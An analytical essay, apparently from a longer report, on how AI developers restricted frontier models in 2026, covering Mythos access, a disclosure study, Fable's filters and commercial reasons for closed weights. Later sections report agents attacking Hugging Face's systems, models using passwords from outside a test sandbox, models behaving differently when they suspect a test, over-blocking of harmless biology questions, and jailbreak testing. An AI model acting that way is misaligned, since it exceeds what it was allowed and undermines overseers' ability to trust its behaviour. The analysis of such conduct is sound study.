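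Companies that repair their own code can patch flaws faster. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that searches code and proposes repairs, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. This somewhat weakens the case for Glasswing, because defenders could already do a lot with a public model. It also suggests that open-source projects needed more people to check and repair flaws at least as much as a better model to find them.

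A long queue of known but unrepaired flaws is a risk. If someone steals the list, or finds the same flaws with another model, finding them early has protected nobody. Repairs carry some risk too, because attackers can study a patch to learn what it fixes and then attack people who have not installed it.

### The reported leak

On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private Discord chat had been using Mythos Preview since the day it was announced. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training company. They had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks.

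Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's systems and had found no sign that any intrusion reached its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*.

Lindner thought a leak was almost inevitable, since thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also said, without giving evidence, that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. The reported route ran through a contractor rather than a partner, so a shorter list of partners would not have closed it.

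The group accessed the model on a server and, as far as anyone has reported, did not obtain its weights, so Anthropic could cut the users off once it identified them. Still, if the report is accurate, the access controls failed on the first day and Anthropic did not notice for two weeks. A more hostile group could have used the model to find many flaws in that time.

### How soon rivals caught up

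In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. OpenAI had already come fairly close with GPT-5.5, which it released on 23 April, sixteen days after the Glasswing announcement.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) collects results from two tests of how well models turn known flaws into working attacks. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GPT-5.5 40.7. On 898 real flaws, Mythos Preview produced working attacks for 157 and GPT-5.5 for 120. The public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards against dangerous cyber work, so attackers could not easily use all of its ability.

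Open-weight models matter more here, because attackers can remove their safeguards. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, scored only 21.4 on ExploitBench. If open models stayed four to seven months behind, as the AI Security Institute had estimated, one equal to Mythos Preview would appear between August and November 2026. Defenders therefore had a useful head start, but it was short for a task that Anthropic said might take years.

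### What happened at the firms with access

Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, studied what the partners did with their access. He used about 177,000 public records that companies and researchers created when they disclosed flaws from January 2024 to October 2026. The firms with access were the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May.

Simply counting their disclosures before and after the launch would not be enough, because the number might have risen anyway. Mosk therefore compared the change with the change over the same months at 267 Chinese firms, whose exclusion from all Anthropic's models predated Mythos Preview. His main comparison covers six months on either side of the launch:

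log(1 + flaws disclosed) = the firm's usual level + the month's general level + β × access

β measures the extra growth in disclosures at the firms with access, and e^β − 1 converts it to a percentage. The method assumes disclosures would have grown at the same proportional rate in both groups without Glasswing.

Mosk estimates β at 0.784, which means that disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms. The estimate is imprecise because there are so few firms, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 229%. A firm with access had disclosed 29 flaws a month on average, so a 120% rise amounts to about 36 more a month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose by about 150%.

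Mosk also varied the comparison to see whether the result survived:

| Comparison | β | Change in disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms (main estimate) | 0.784 | +120% |
| Chinese and Russian firms | 0.785 | +120% |
| Chinese firms, allowing the firms with access their own growth trend | 0.687 | +99% |
| Chinese firms, with access to Opus 4.6 counted separately | 0.486 | +63% |
| 26 large firms outside China, up to May 2026 | 0.339 | +40% |
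| Pretending that access began a year earlier | −0.034 | No clear change |

Adding Russian firms makes almost no difference because they contribute only ten flaws. The last row is reassuring because it shows no effect a year before the programme existed, and finding one would have meant the method was unreliable.

The most important qualification is the 63% estimate, which counts Opus 4.6 separately. Chinese firms could not use that model either, and Anthropic released it in February, two months before the launch. Some of the 120% may therefore come from access to a model that was on general sale elsewhere. But 63% may be too low, because Mosk's adjustment credits Opus 4.6 with everything from February onwards, including March, when some partners were already using Mythos Preview.

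The effect is smaller in the comparison with firms outside China partly because of timing. Mosk had to end that comparison in May because some of those firms may have joined in June, but disclosures rose most in the summer. He also treats the 26 firms as lacking access until June, although Anthropic had admitted more than 40 unnamed organisations in April. In its May update, Anthropic gave Cloudflare, one of the 26, as an example of a partner. Cloudflare publishes too few flaws to affect the result much, but any other partners among the 26 would make the effect look smaller than it was.

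The extra disclosures seem substantive. They include flaws that automatic tests cannot confirm, such as missing permission checks, as well as the memory errors that AI finds most easily. The typical wait between registering a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, so the firms were not just clearing out old reports.

It is less clear that Mythos Preview found most of them. The average firm's own staff went from finding about 4 of the published flaws a month to 32, as one would expect from a powerful new tool. But outside reports also tripled, from 18 to 54, and accounted for more of the total increase. Some of these may have come from organisations with access, such as Anthropic itself, but reports from individual researchers with no known employer tripled too, and Mosk says external researchers could use only public models. Better public tools, or greater interest in these firms'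 software, therefore probably caused part of the rise.

Mosk found no sign that the firms became slower at repairs. He can rule out an increase of more than about 13% in the time they took to fix flaws reported by one large outside programme. But he could observe only flaws that somebody had fixed and disclosed, so his finding is consistent with the shortage of maintainers. The firms with access together published about 470 extra flaws a month, while Glasswing's partners said they had found over 10,000 serious ones in the first month. The rest might still have been waiting for repair.

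### What attackers did

A head start is meant to reduce successful attacks, but the evidence that it does is weaker. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the flaws in these firms' software within a month of disclosure. That share then fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. Most of the fall was in zero-days, which in Mosk's study means flaws that attackers were already using when the public learned of them.

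But the firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch. Before the launch, these made up 1.9% of the roughly 343 flaws the firms published each month. If the firms publish two thirds more flaws and attackers exploit the same 6.5, the share falls to 1.1% even though no attacks have been prevented.

Mosk makes this point himself and calls the fall in the share "suggestive rather than established". His counts are so small that he could have missed a moderate rise or fall in attacks, but he can rule out a doubling.

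The unchanged number is still mildly good news for defenders. Publishing a flaw tells attackers about it, and the extra flaws looked as dangerous as earlier ones on a standard scoring system, so attackers could have exploited many more flaws but apparently did not. Before Glasswing began, attackers had probably already prepared most of the zero-days they used in its first six months, so any reduction in zero-days might also take longer to appear. Repairs protect only the users who install them, and the study does not show whether users did.

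### Access for some and denial to others

Mosk measures the effect of having Mythos Preview compared with having weaker AI tools. Even a perfect estimate of that effect would not show that Anthropic was right to keep the model from everyone else. To measure the effect of the restriction, he would need to compare it with a general release, and there was none to observe.

If Anthropic had released the model to everyone on 7 April, the launch partners could still have searched their software, and thousands of smaller companies and independent researchers could have searched theirs too. But attackers would also have had the model, and could have used each new flaw at once, while defenders had to write a repair and persuade people to install it. The restriction did good overall if it prevented more harm from attacks than it caused by keeping other defenders from repairing their software. Mosk's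 results leave both amounts unknown.

The record of attacks does not show whether the restriction helped either, because an unchanged number of exploited flaws fits two explanations. Attackers may have left the extra flaws alone because they lacked Mythos Preview, in which case the restriction helped, or they may already have had as many flaws as they could use.

A stronger argument for delay is that attackers may be able to move faster than defenders can patch. Anthropic reported that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious open-source flaw after being told about it. A model that can find a flaw and write a working attack in much less time gives attackers an advantage during those two weeks. This supports giving the makers of widely used software access first, but it is a weaker reason to refuse a hospital that wants to search its own systems.

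### The defenders who were left out

Independent researchers look for flaws in companies' software and often earn money for each one they report. Mosk followed 7,237 of these researchers and teams who were credited with at least one flaw in 2024. Those who had worked only on the software of firms with access later reported 57% fewer flaws in that software than researchers who had never worked on it. They found about two and a half times as many in other firms' software, and were no less likely to be active.

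For researchers who had done most of their work on these firms' software, the fall came to only about one flaw fewer every two years. Their numbers had also been drifting down in 2025, before anyone had Mythos Preview. The fall applies only to researchers who were already active in 2024, whereas outside reports as a whole rose. So restricted access may have cost some researchers income, but it does not seem to have driven them out. If they moved to software that nobody was searching with Mythos Preview, users of that software benefited.

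Smaller firms get some protection without access, because they run Windows, Linux and Firefox like everyone else. But they must install the repairs, and after April there were many more to install. Nobody in the programme was looking for flaws in the software that small firms had written for themselves. Lindner expected smaller companies to suffer most from attacks that use AI.

Some of them could not afford Mythos Preview even if Anthropic gave them access. The AI Security Institute allowed the model up to 100 million tokens for each attempt in its simulations. At Anthropic's listed prices, without discounts, that many tokens would cost between $2,500 and $12,500, depending on the mix of input and output tokens.

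In June, when about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. On 6 October it opened a wider programme in which security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access.

Other countries also depended on Anthropic's choices. All the launch partners were headquartered in the United States. The June expansion added organisations elsewhere but still excluded companies controlled from China or Russia. Mosk compares this to an export control set by a private company. Excluding Chinese companies has a security rationale, because Chinese law requires companies to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days. If Huawei had used Mythos Preview, the Chinese government could have learned of new flaws in Huawei's equipment before customers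 had a fix.

The exclusion also creates risks outside China. Among the Chinese firms, the makers of Tenda and TOTOLINK routers account for the most flaws in Mosk's data. Attackers use such routers to build large networks of infected devices, which they can use to attack anyone, including the firms that had Mythos Preview.

### When the head start should end

A developer should decide when to widen access by asking whether another month of exclusive access would prevent more harm than it causes by leaving other defenders without the model. Waiting until defenders had repaired every flaw would mean waiting forever, because programmers keep writing new ones. Exclusive access is most valuable in the first months, when the partners can repair the worst flaws in the most widely used software. Later repairs probably matter less, and the restriction protects less as open-weight models catch up.

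Anthropic used a different condition. In May it said it would make models of this class generally available once it had safeguards strong enough to prevent their misuse, which no company then had. In June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public on that basis, only weeks after it had counted 75 of 530 serious open-source flaws as fixed. Under this rule, the restriction can end long before defenders finish their repairs, or continue well after repairs are no longer the reason for it.

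## Waiting for safeguards, and releasing a restricted version

Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, less than three months after finding no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out. Whether this suggests that Anthropic changed its mind, or that the danger was never real, depends on what the company had claimed.

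A developer that calls a model too dangerous to release may mean that no filter would be enough. The decision could then change only if defences improved or someone else released an equally capable model. The developer may instead mean that the model is too dangerous to release until protections work. This is a milder claim about the danger, but it commits the developer to more, because it must then build the protections, show that they work and release the model.

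Anthropic had made the milder claim in April, and releasing the model with new safeguards was consistent with it. News reports often left out the condition about safeguards. Mint, for example, wrote that Anthropic had called Mythos too dangerous to release widely.

The condition was vague, though. Safeguards work only to some degree, and Anthropic decided for itself what degree was enough.

### One model in two forms

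Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. The difference is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests for signs of misuse. In June, Fable's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation. When one flagged a request in Anthropic's apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Programmers who used Fable through the API got a refusal with a reason, unless they had arranged for Opus to take over.

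Anthropic removes some of these safeguards from Mythos 5, one field at a time. Members of Project Glasswing got the model without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic planned a separate programme to give selected biologists the model without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones still in place. A vetted cancer researcher would therefore get no extra help with hacking. Anthropic charged the same price for both versions.

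By November, business customers outside the vetting programme could also use Mythos through Anthropic's code scanner, Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Here Anthropic restricts what people can do with the model instead of who can use it.

Anthropic published some evidence that Fable's safeguards worked. It paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets round the safeguards on nearly any request, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. Another outside tester asked Fable for help with planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defences. Fable never complied, even when the tester tried 30 publicly known tricks. But each was a single request, and a determined attacker would keep trying. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress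 towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test.

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such jailbreaks. It aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch attackers before they do much damage. To help with this, it began keeping all traffic to these models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, so the public release meant less privacy for all their users.

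### Why biology was blocked so broadly

The biology filter was much less selective than the cybersecurity filter. At launch, it sent almost every biology question to Opus, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) later acknowledged.

The company's reasons came partly from its own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered fungus that attacks rice. Three of the six teams included a specialist in plant disease, but two of the teams without one outperformed all three. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI.

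The result suggests that the model can partly replace rare expertise, though six teams are too few to prove much and the task was a beneficial one. A shortage of expertise is one of the main barriers to developing new biological weapons. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for help with novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

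A filter also has trouble telling legitimate biology from weapons work. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the germ it protects against. They developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone who wanted a weapon could describe the work in the same terms. Anthropic therefore made its filter very cautious, and said that a more precise one would have delayed Fable for everyone by weeks or months.

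### Over-blocking

Over-blocking is when a safeguard refuses or reroutes harmless requests. Users reported a lot of it in Fable's first days. According to Mint, one user posted a screenshot in which Fable would not answer "Tell me about mitochondria". Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, could not get an answer to anything, even "hello", and suspected that the biology in his past chats was triggering the filter. He objected to one company deciding which questions people could ask.

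Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but that average doesn't show which users are affected most. Suppose, with invented figures, that people hold a million sessions with Fable, that 40,000 of them concern biology, and that 100 of those involve someone planning harm. A filter that blocks all biology would stop all 100 while affecting only 4% of sessions. But it would block biologists every time they asked about their field, and 399 of every 400 sessions it blocked would be harmless.

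The safeguards also limited other users, though less severely. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports scores of 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks. The two are the same model with different safeguards, so the filters probably account for most of the gap.

One defence of the filters is that they left nobody worse off. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the realistic alternative to Fable was Opus all the time, not unrestricted Mythos, so a user whom the filter sent back to Opus in 5% of sessions was still better off in the other 95%.

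This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Anthropic should have held Fable back until the filters improved, but a weaker one to a biologist, who gained almost nothing from the release and could reasonably ask for the better filter sooner. It also depends on users getting Opus and knowing it, and neither was true for one group of users in June.

### The hidden limits on building AI

One paragraph in the 319-page system card for Fable 5 described a safeguard that worked differently from the rest. When someone asked for help developing the most advanced language models, such as designing the chips or the systems for training them, Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful without telling the user. Willison (2026) quoted the paragraph at length in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

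The card listed three methods Anthropic could use: rewriting the user's prompt before it reached the model, pushing the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it answered, or adjusting a small part of its weights. Anthropic estimated that these methods would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

These percentages are tiny, but they call for the same caution as the 5%. If every organisation sent Anthropic the same amount of traffic, 0.03% of the total would be at least 30% of the affected organisations' traffic. AI developers probably send far more than the average customer, so the true share was likely lower, but it may not have been negligible for them.

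Anthropic's stated reason was to avoid speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems without equivalent safeguards. It said it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, and it argued that a technical limit would stop those most willing to break the terms.

None of this explains why the limit had to be secret, and Anthropic gave its reason only after the backlash, in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard for ways around it, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one could be narrower, produce fewer false alarms and ship sooner. Hiding the limit therefore saved time, as blocking too much had done in biology.

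Critics attacked the policy within hours. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called it "appalling" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, called it "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the case that safety was a cover for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that researchers using AI against cancer or Alzheimer's disease would find the model "a bit dumb" when they reached the AI part of their work. Sayash Kapoor, who had worked on the idea of marginal risk, told Mint that he had rarely seen a safeguard meet such "uniform disdain".

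Many of these critics could accept visible filters. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called the cybersecurity and biology filters frustrating but consistent with Anthropic's views, and called the limits on AI development the damaging part.

The next day, Anthropic apologised, saying it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It said it would now visibly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8, as it did with those about biology, and warned that users might see more false alarms as a result. It kept the limit itself. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to stop refusing this category of request. *Behold Mythos!*, in the newsletter The Batch, called it worrying that a company would hinder customers from building rival technology, even when it told them it was doing so.

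### Why hiding a limit does more harm than showing it

Anthropic had disclosed the policy but hid each use of it, which was enough to cause trouble well beyond the 0.03% of traffic.

Every model sometimes gives poor answers. A user who knows that some of these are deliberate, but not which ones, has to wonder whether each one is. For example, Futurism reported that the research firm SemiAnalysis complained that Fable was already filtering its work on running models efficiently. Anthropic had said that the limits were narrow and would leave the vast majority of AI research unaffected. SemiAnalysis may have been wrong, or the limits may have been broader than Anthropic intended, but no outsider could find out because the safeguard was hidden.

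A user whose answer is weakened without notice could also end up worse off than before Fable existed, because they may build on that answer and are paying twice the price of Opus 4.8 for it. If a visible filter sends them to Opus instead, they get a full-strength answer from Opus or can take the question to another company's model.

The damage to outside evaluation is even more serious. Suppose an independent researcher wants to know how much Fable could speed up AI development, and asks it to design part of a training system. If the design is poor, the model may lack the skill, or the safeguard may have made the answer worse. If the safeguard was the cause, the researcher would probably report that the model was weaker than it was. Outsiders had particular reason to measure this ability because Anthropic considered it dangerous enough to restrict.

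Testers who worked with Anthropic before the release, such as the research organisation METR, were in a better position, because the company gives outside evaluators different versions of a model, including some that haven't been trained against giving harmful answers. But the public then has to rely on testers the company chose. Visible filters also distort tests, but people can correct for the distortion. When Anthropic published Fable 5.1's results, it could state on which tests the model had scored zero for tasks that the safeguards interrupted.

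### How the limits changed

Anthropic said at launch that the filters were stricter than it wanted and that it would narrow them. Its later announcements show how much it narrowed them.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic changed | What the public version still did not do |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June (Fable 5) | First public release | Cybersecurity tasks and nearly all biology and chemistry |
| 7 August | About 85% fewer biology requests rerouted | Virology, toxicology, molecular design |
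| 1 September (Fable 5.1) | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions; users may search for software flaws | Writing exploits, penetration testing (trial attacks on a system), professional biology |
| 9 November (Fable 5.2) | About 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 | Writing exploits, penetration testing, most biology research |

Together, these figures suggest that of every 100 biology requests the filters would have caught in June, they caught about nine in November. For cybersecurity, the number is about 16. These estimates are rough because Anthropic did not measure the same thing each time. In August it described the 85% as a fall in all biology-related rerouting, but in September as a fall in rerouting of harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine.

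A fall in blocks can also have several causes. The filter may have become more accurate. The company may have loosened its rules, as Anthropic partly did in September when it allowed searches for software flaws. Or users annoyed by the filter may have stopped asking. Unutmaz, for example, would have had little reason to keep sending questions to a model that did not answer a greeting.

The order of the changes is more informative than the percentages. Anthropic first lifted its restrictions on medical and classroom questions, then on finding software flaws, and kept those on exploits and professional biology. One would expect this order if Anthropic was trying, as it said, to separate harmless requests from dangerous ones.

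### Getting into the trusted programmes

The restriction stays in place for the people whose work it affects until Anthropic admits them to a trusted-access programme, and this took longer than the launch announcement implied. In June Anthropic said that some biomedical researchers and companies would be able to join "in the coming weeks". In August it was still limiting researchers in biology and chemistry to its Opus models, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*. By 1 September it had enrolled the first participants, in partnership with the American government, but only organisations in the United States could then use Mythos 5.1.

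By November, organisations doing useful work in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos through two verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). This is an improvement on a list that the company draws up itself, because a hospital or a small security firm can put itself forward. How much it helps depends on how many applicants get access and how long they wait.

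### Google and OpenAI

Other large developers also restricted their strongest models in 2026, but not always by releasing two versions of one model. On 30 September Google said it would release Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, only to a limited group for now, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This was more like Mythos Preview in April than Fable in June, since Argon had no public version with the risky parts blocked, so ordinary users couldn't use it for harmless work either.

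OpenAI gave its restricted model a separate name, GPT-6 Cyber, and a specialised purpose. Few people outside the security profession would have wanted this model, so restricting it deprived the public of less than withholding a general one would have.

It is hard to tell from published scores which company is holding back the more dangerous model. In a comparison that Anthropic published, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on a test of cyberattack skills called CyScenarioBench, and GPT-6 Cyber scored 61%. But each company's score came from its own set of tasks, so the difference could be due to the tasks as easily as the models.

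### When the model itself is the problem

All these safeguards are designed for dangers that come from the user. They do little about a model's own unauthorised behaviour, which led OpenAI to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. If someone asks such a model to repair a program and it uses a password without permission, a filter on requests will not catch this, because the request was harmless.

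OpenAI paused some of its work on models after its agents attacked Hugging Face's systems in July. On 1 September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) mentioned the pause, along with rumours that OpenAI had meant to release GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of 6.1, earlier in the summer.

A developer that withholds a model on this ground needs evidence about what the model does when nobody has asked it to misbehave. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2 are an example of such evidence. The company ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for testing. Most of the tasks were impossible unless the model broke out. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security.

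The fall to 3.1% suggests rapid progress, though part of it may not carry over to ordinary use. The newest models more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes behavior in real use harder to predict.

The 39% also shows that the decision to release a model depends heavily on where a company sets its limit. Anthropic had Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on the market from June, and had judged the risk from their conduct very low. The sandbox was weaker than a real one and the tasks were unusual, so the 39% result and Anthropic's judgement can both be right. But a company could have cited a figure like that to delay a model on grounds of conduct, or explained it away to release one, depending on which it wanted.

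A model delayed over its conduct may also never be released. If OpenAI trains a better-behaved successor, it has no reason to go back to GPT-6.1 Astra. The public would then have lost some months of access to a model that capable, and how many depends on when OpenAI releases an equally capable one.

### Signs that a delay is temporary

Almost any company that restricts a model can call the restriction temporary, but the claim means more if the company says beforehand what would end the restriction. A date is easy to check, but the safeguards may not be ready by then. A test is better if someone outside the company can tell whether the model has passed. Anthropic's condition in April, safeguards that reliably prevent misuse, does not meet this standard. Anthropic could have named an outside tester, the hours of testing the safeguards had to withstand, and the largest share of harmless requests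 they could block.

Even if the restrictions on each model are brief, a group of users may be restricted indefinitely, because every new model starts with the limits in place. Professional biologists without special access were in this position from June to November. Their fallback model improved from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, but Fable improved too, so they stayed behind.

How much biologists lose by using Opus instead of Mythos depends on the task. In a test of designing proteins that attach to a chosen target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scored 82.6%. If the models are that close, a biologist loses little by using Opus, but keeping Mythos from someone Anthropic already trusts with an unrestricted Opus also adds little safety.

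Joseph Perla, whose company directs customers' requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. Over-blocking was therefore costing Anthropic business, which is some evidence that it didn't keep the broad filters for profit. The lost business also gave Anthropic a commercial reason to loosen the filters before it was safe.

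Anthropic said that Fable 5.2's safeguards were as robust as those of 5.1, despite blocking 55% less. To check a claim like this, outsiders have to test the same version for both kinds of error, measuring how many harmless requests the filter blocks and how much work it takes to get a dangerous one through. Blocking fewer harmless requests is an improvement only if dangerous ones are still as hard to get through.

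## Business reasons for keeping a model closed

Companies also keep models closed to make money, and some say so. Losing customers gave Anthropic a commercial reason to loosen the filters on Claude Fable. It had no commercial reason to publish the model's weights, because anyone who downloaded them could have sold the same service.

### Why giving away weights is expensive

A developer pays to train a model once, and the bill can be enormous. GPT-4 cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build, according to Bommasani and colleagues. After that, copying the weights costs almost nothing, and the main expense is the computing time needed to answer each request. A developer that sells answers has to cover both costs:

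break-even price = cost of serving one unit + training cost ÷ units sold

A hypothetical model costs $500 million to train and $2 per million tokens to run. Its developer expects to sell 100 million units of a million tokens each before a better model replaces it, so it has to charge $7 per unit to break even. If it publishes the weights, any company with enough chips can offer the same model without paying to train it. That company can charge $3 and still make a profit. If the developer matches this price, it recovers only $100 million of its $500 million training cost, even if it keeps every customer.

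Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, reports that most leading developers keep their models private for business reasons. Those reasons are weaker for a company that doesn't rely on its models for income, and openness can also bring commercial benefits. OpenAI (2024) told a US government agency that companies release weights partly to build their brand, recruit staff and attract outside programmers who improve their technology. A developer can also publish weights under a licence that bans commercial use, though it then has to catch people who break the licence.

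A company can reasonably want to recover the cost of training a model. If none could, companies would train fewer large models, and the public would have neither weights nor API access for the ones that were never trained. Drug companies recover the cost of research in a similar way, by charging far more for a pill than it costs to make. But they usually rely on patents, which expire and require the owner to publish how the invention works. A developer that keeps its weights and methods secret has no such time limit and doesn't have to publish how its model works.

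Revenue does not explain every restriction, though. It gives a company a reason to keep the weights private and sell access, but no obvious reason to turn away paying customers. A company that turns them away probably has another reason, such as danger or a shortage of chips.

### OpenAI on GPT-3 and GPT-4

In June 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 through an API, seven months after it published the weights of GPT-2. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for the change. Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so large that hardly anyone except big companies could run them, so an API would bring them to smaller businesses. And if people misused a model, OpenAI could change who had access to it.

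The second reason supports offering an API, but it doesn't count against publishing the weights, since a developer can do both. Small businesses might even have paid less if other companies could have run GPT-3 and competed to serve them. OpenAI repeated the other two reasons, revenue and misuse, when it described the decision to the government agency four years later.

OpenAI did act on its concern about misuse. At first it opened the API only to a limited group, and it reviewed each customer's application before launch, which probably cost it some sales. It later worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI pointed out in 2024 that it could not have done this if the hackers had been running the models on their own machines.

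OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and, unlike with earlier models, did not publish how it had built it. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) attributes this to "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", without specifying which reason applied to which detail. OpenAI said it planned to share more details with outsiders who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

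Vincent, in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, quotes Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for keeping GPT-4 closed. Sutskever said that GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a very long time to build, and that many other companies wanted to do the same. He expected safety to matter more as models became more powerful.

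A senior insider said that the less flattering reason mattered more, which is better evidence about motive than outsiders usually get. OpenAI's own research fits his ranking. In 2024 the company cited a study in which it had tested whether GPT-4 could help people create biological threats and had found no significant marginal risk.

Some critics accepted the commercial reason but still objected to the secrecy. William Falcon, head of the software company Lightning AI, said OpenAI had every right to make the decision as a business, but asked how outside researchers could suggest fixes when the model went wrong. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car, which he would not trust if it had never trained in snow. He said nobody could tell where GPT-4's gaps were without knowing its training data. Sutskever agreed that it would be good for more people to study the models, and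 said OpenAI gave some research institutions access to do so.

OpenAI may also have wanted to avoid copyright lawsuits, a third reason that it did not give. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the web, some of it probably under copyright, and artists were already suing several makers of image generators. Vincent asked Sutskever whether legal risk was why OpenAI withheld its training data. Sutskever answered that training data was technology, and that OpenAI kept it secret for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in the data.

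Bommasani and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about why companies withhold information. The three developers in their index that released weights scored 53% on average for disclosing the data, labour and computing behind their models, while the closed developers averaged 9%. Competition could easily explain that gap. But none of the ten developers got any points for disclosing the copyright status of its data. Fear of lawsuits explains this better than competition does, though tracing who owns billions of pieces of text would also take a great deal of work.

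Sutskever expected that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was unwise. Less than two years later, Sam Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI was on the wrong side of history and needed a different open-source strategy. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) linked the remark to the success of DeepSeek, whose open models had shaken the industry. Altman added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed with him, according to Dawn's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman says it needs new open-source strategy* (2025).

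OpenAI tested gpt-oss for danger before it released the weights that August. But a rival's success seems to have prompted its return to open models, since Altman cited no new evidence that they were safe. Fortune (2025) reported that in March Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had argued for a balance of open and closed models so that American AI would prevail over Chinese AI. Competition can therefore push a company towards openness as well as away from it.

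### AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind was more direct about its commercial reason for restricting AlphaFold 3. The previous version, AlphaFold 2, predicts the shape of a protein, and DeepMind released its code in 2021. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins interact with DNA, RNA and small molecules, which include most drugs. Abramson, Adler and colleagues described the new model in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, published in Nature on 8 May 2024. Most of them worked at DeepMind or at Isomorphic Labs, a company that DeepMind's owner had set up to develop drugs with AI.

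Nature published the paper without the model's code or weights. Readers got pseudocode, which outlines a program's steps but cannot be run, and a free website for non-commercial use. At first the site allowed each user ten predictions a day. It accepted only a fixed list of small molecules, so researchers could not use it to predict how a new drug might attach to a protein, according to GEN, a biotechnology magazine.

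Roland Dunbrack of the Fox Chase Cancer Center reviewed the AlphaFold3 paper for Nature. He repeatedly asked for the code but did not get it, and told the editors that publishing without it would be a mistake. He and nine other scientists, including Wankowicz and Beltrao, then wrote a public letter to the journal, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. They accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but objected to a company getting the prestige of a scientific paper for claims that others cannot reproduce. They expected that turning the paper's pseudocode into a working program would take months. More than 1,000 people had signed the letter by the end of May.

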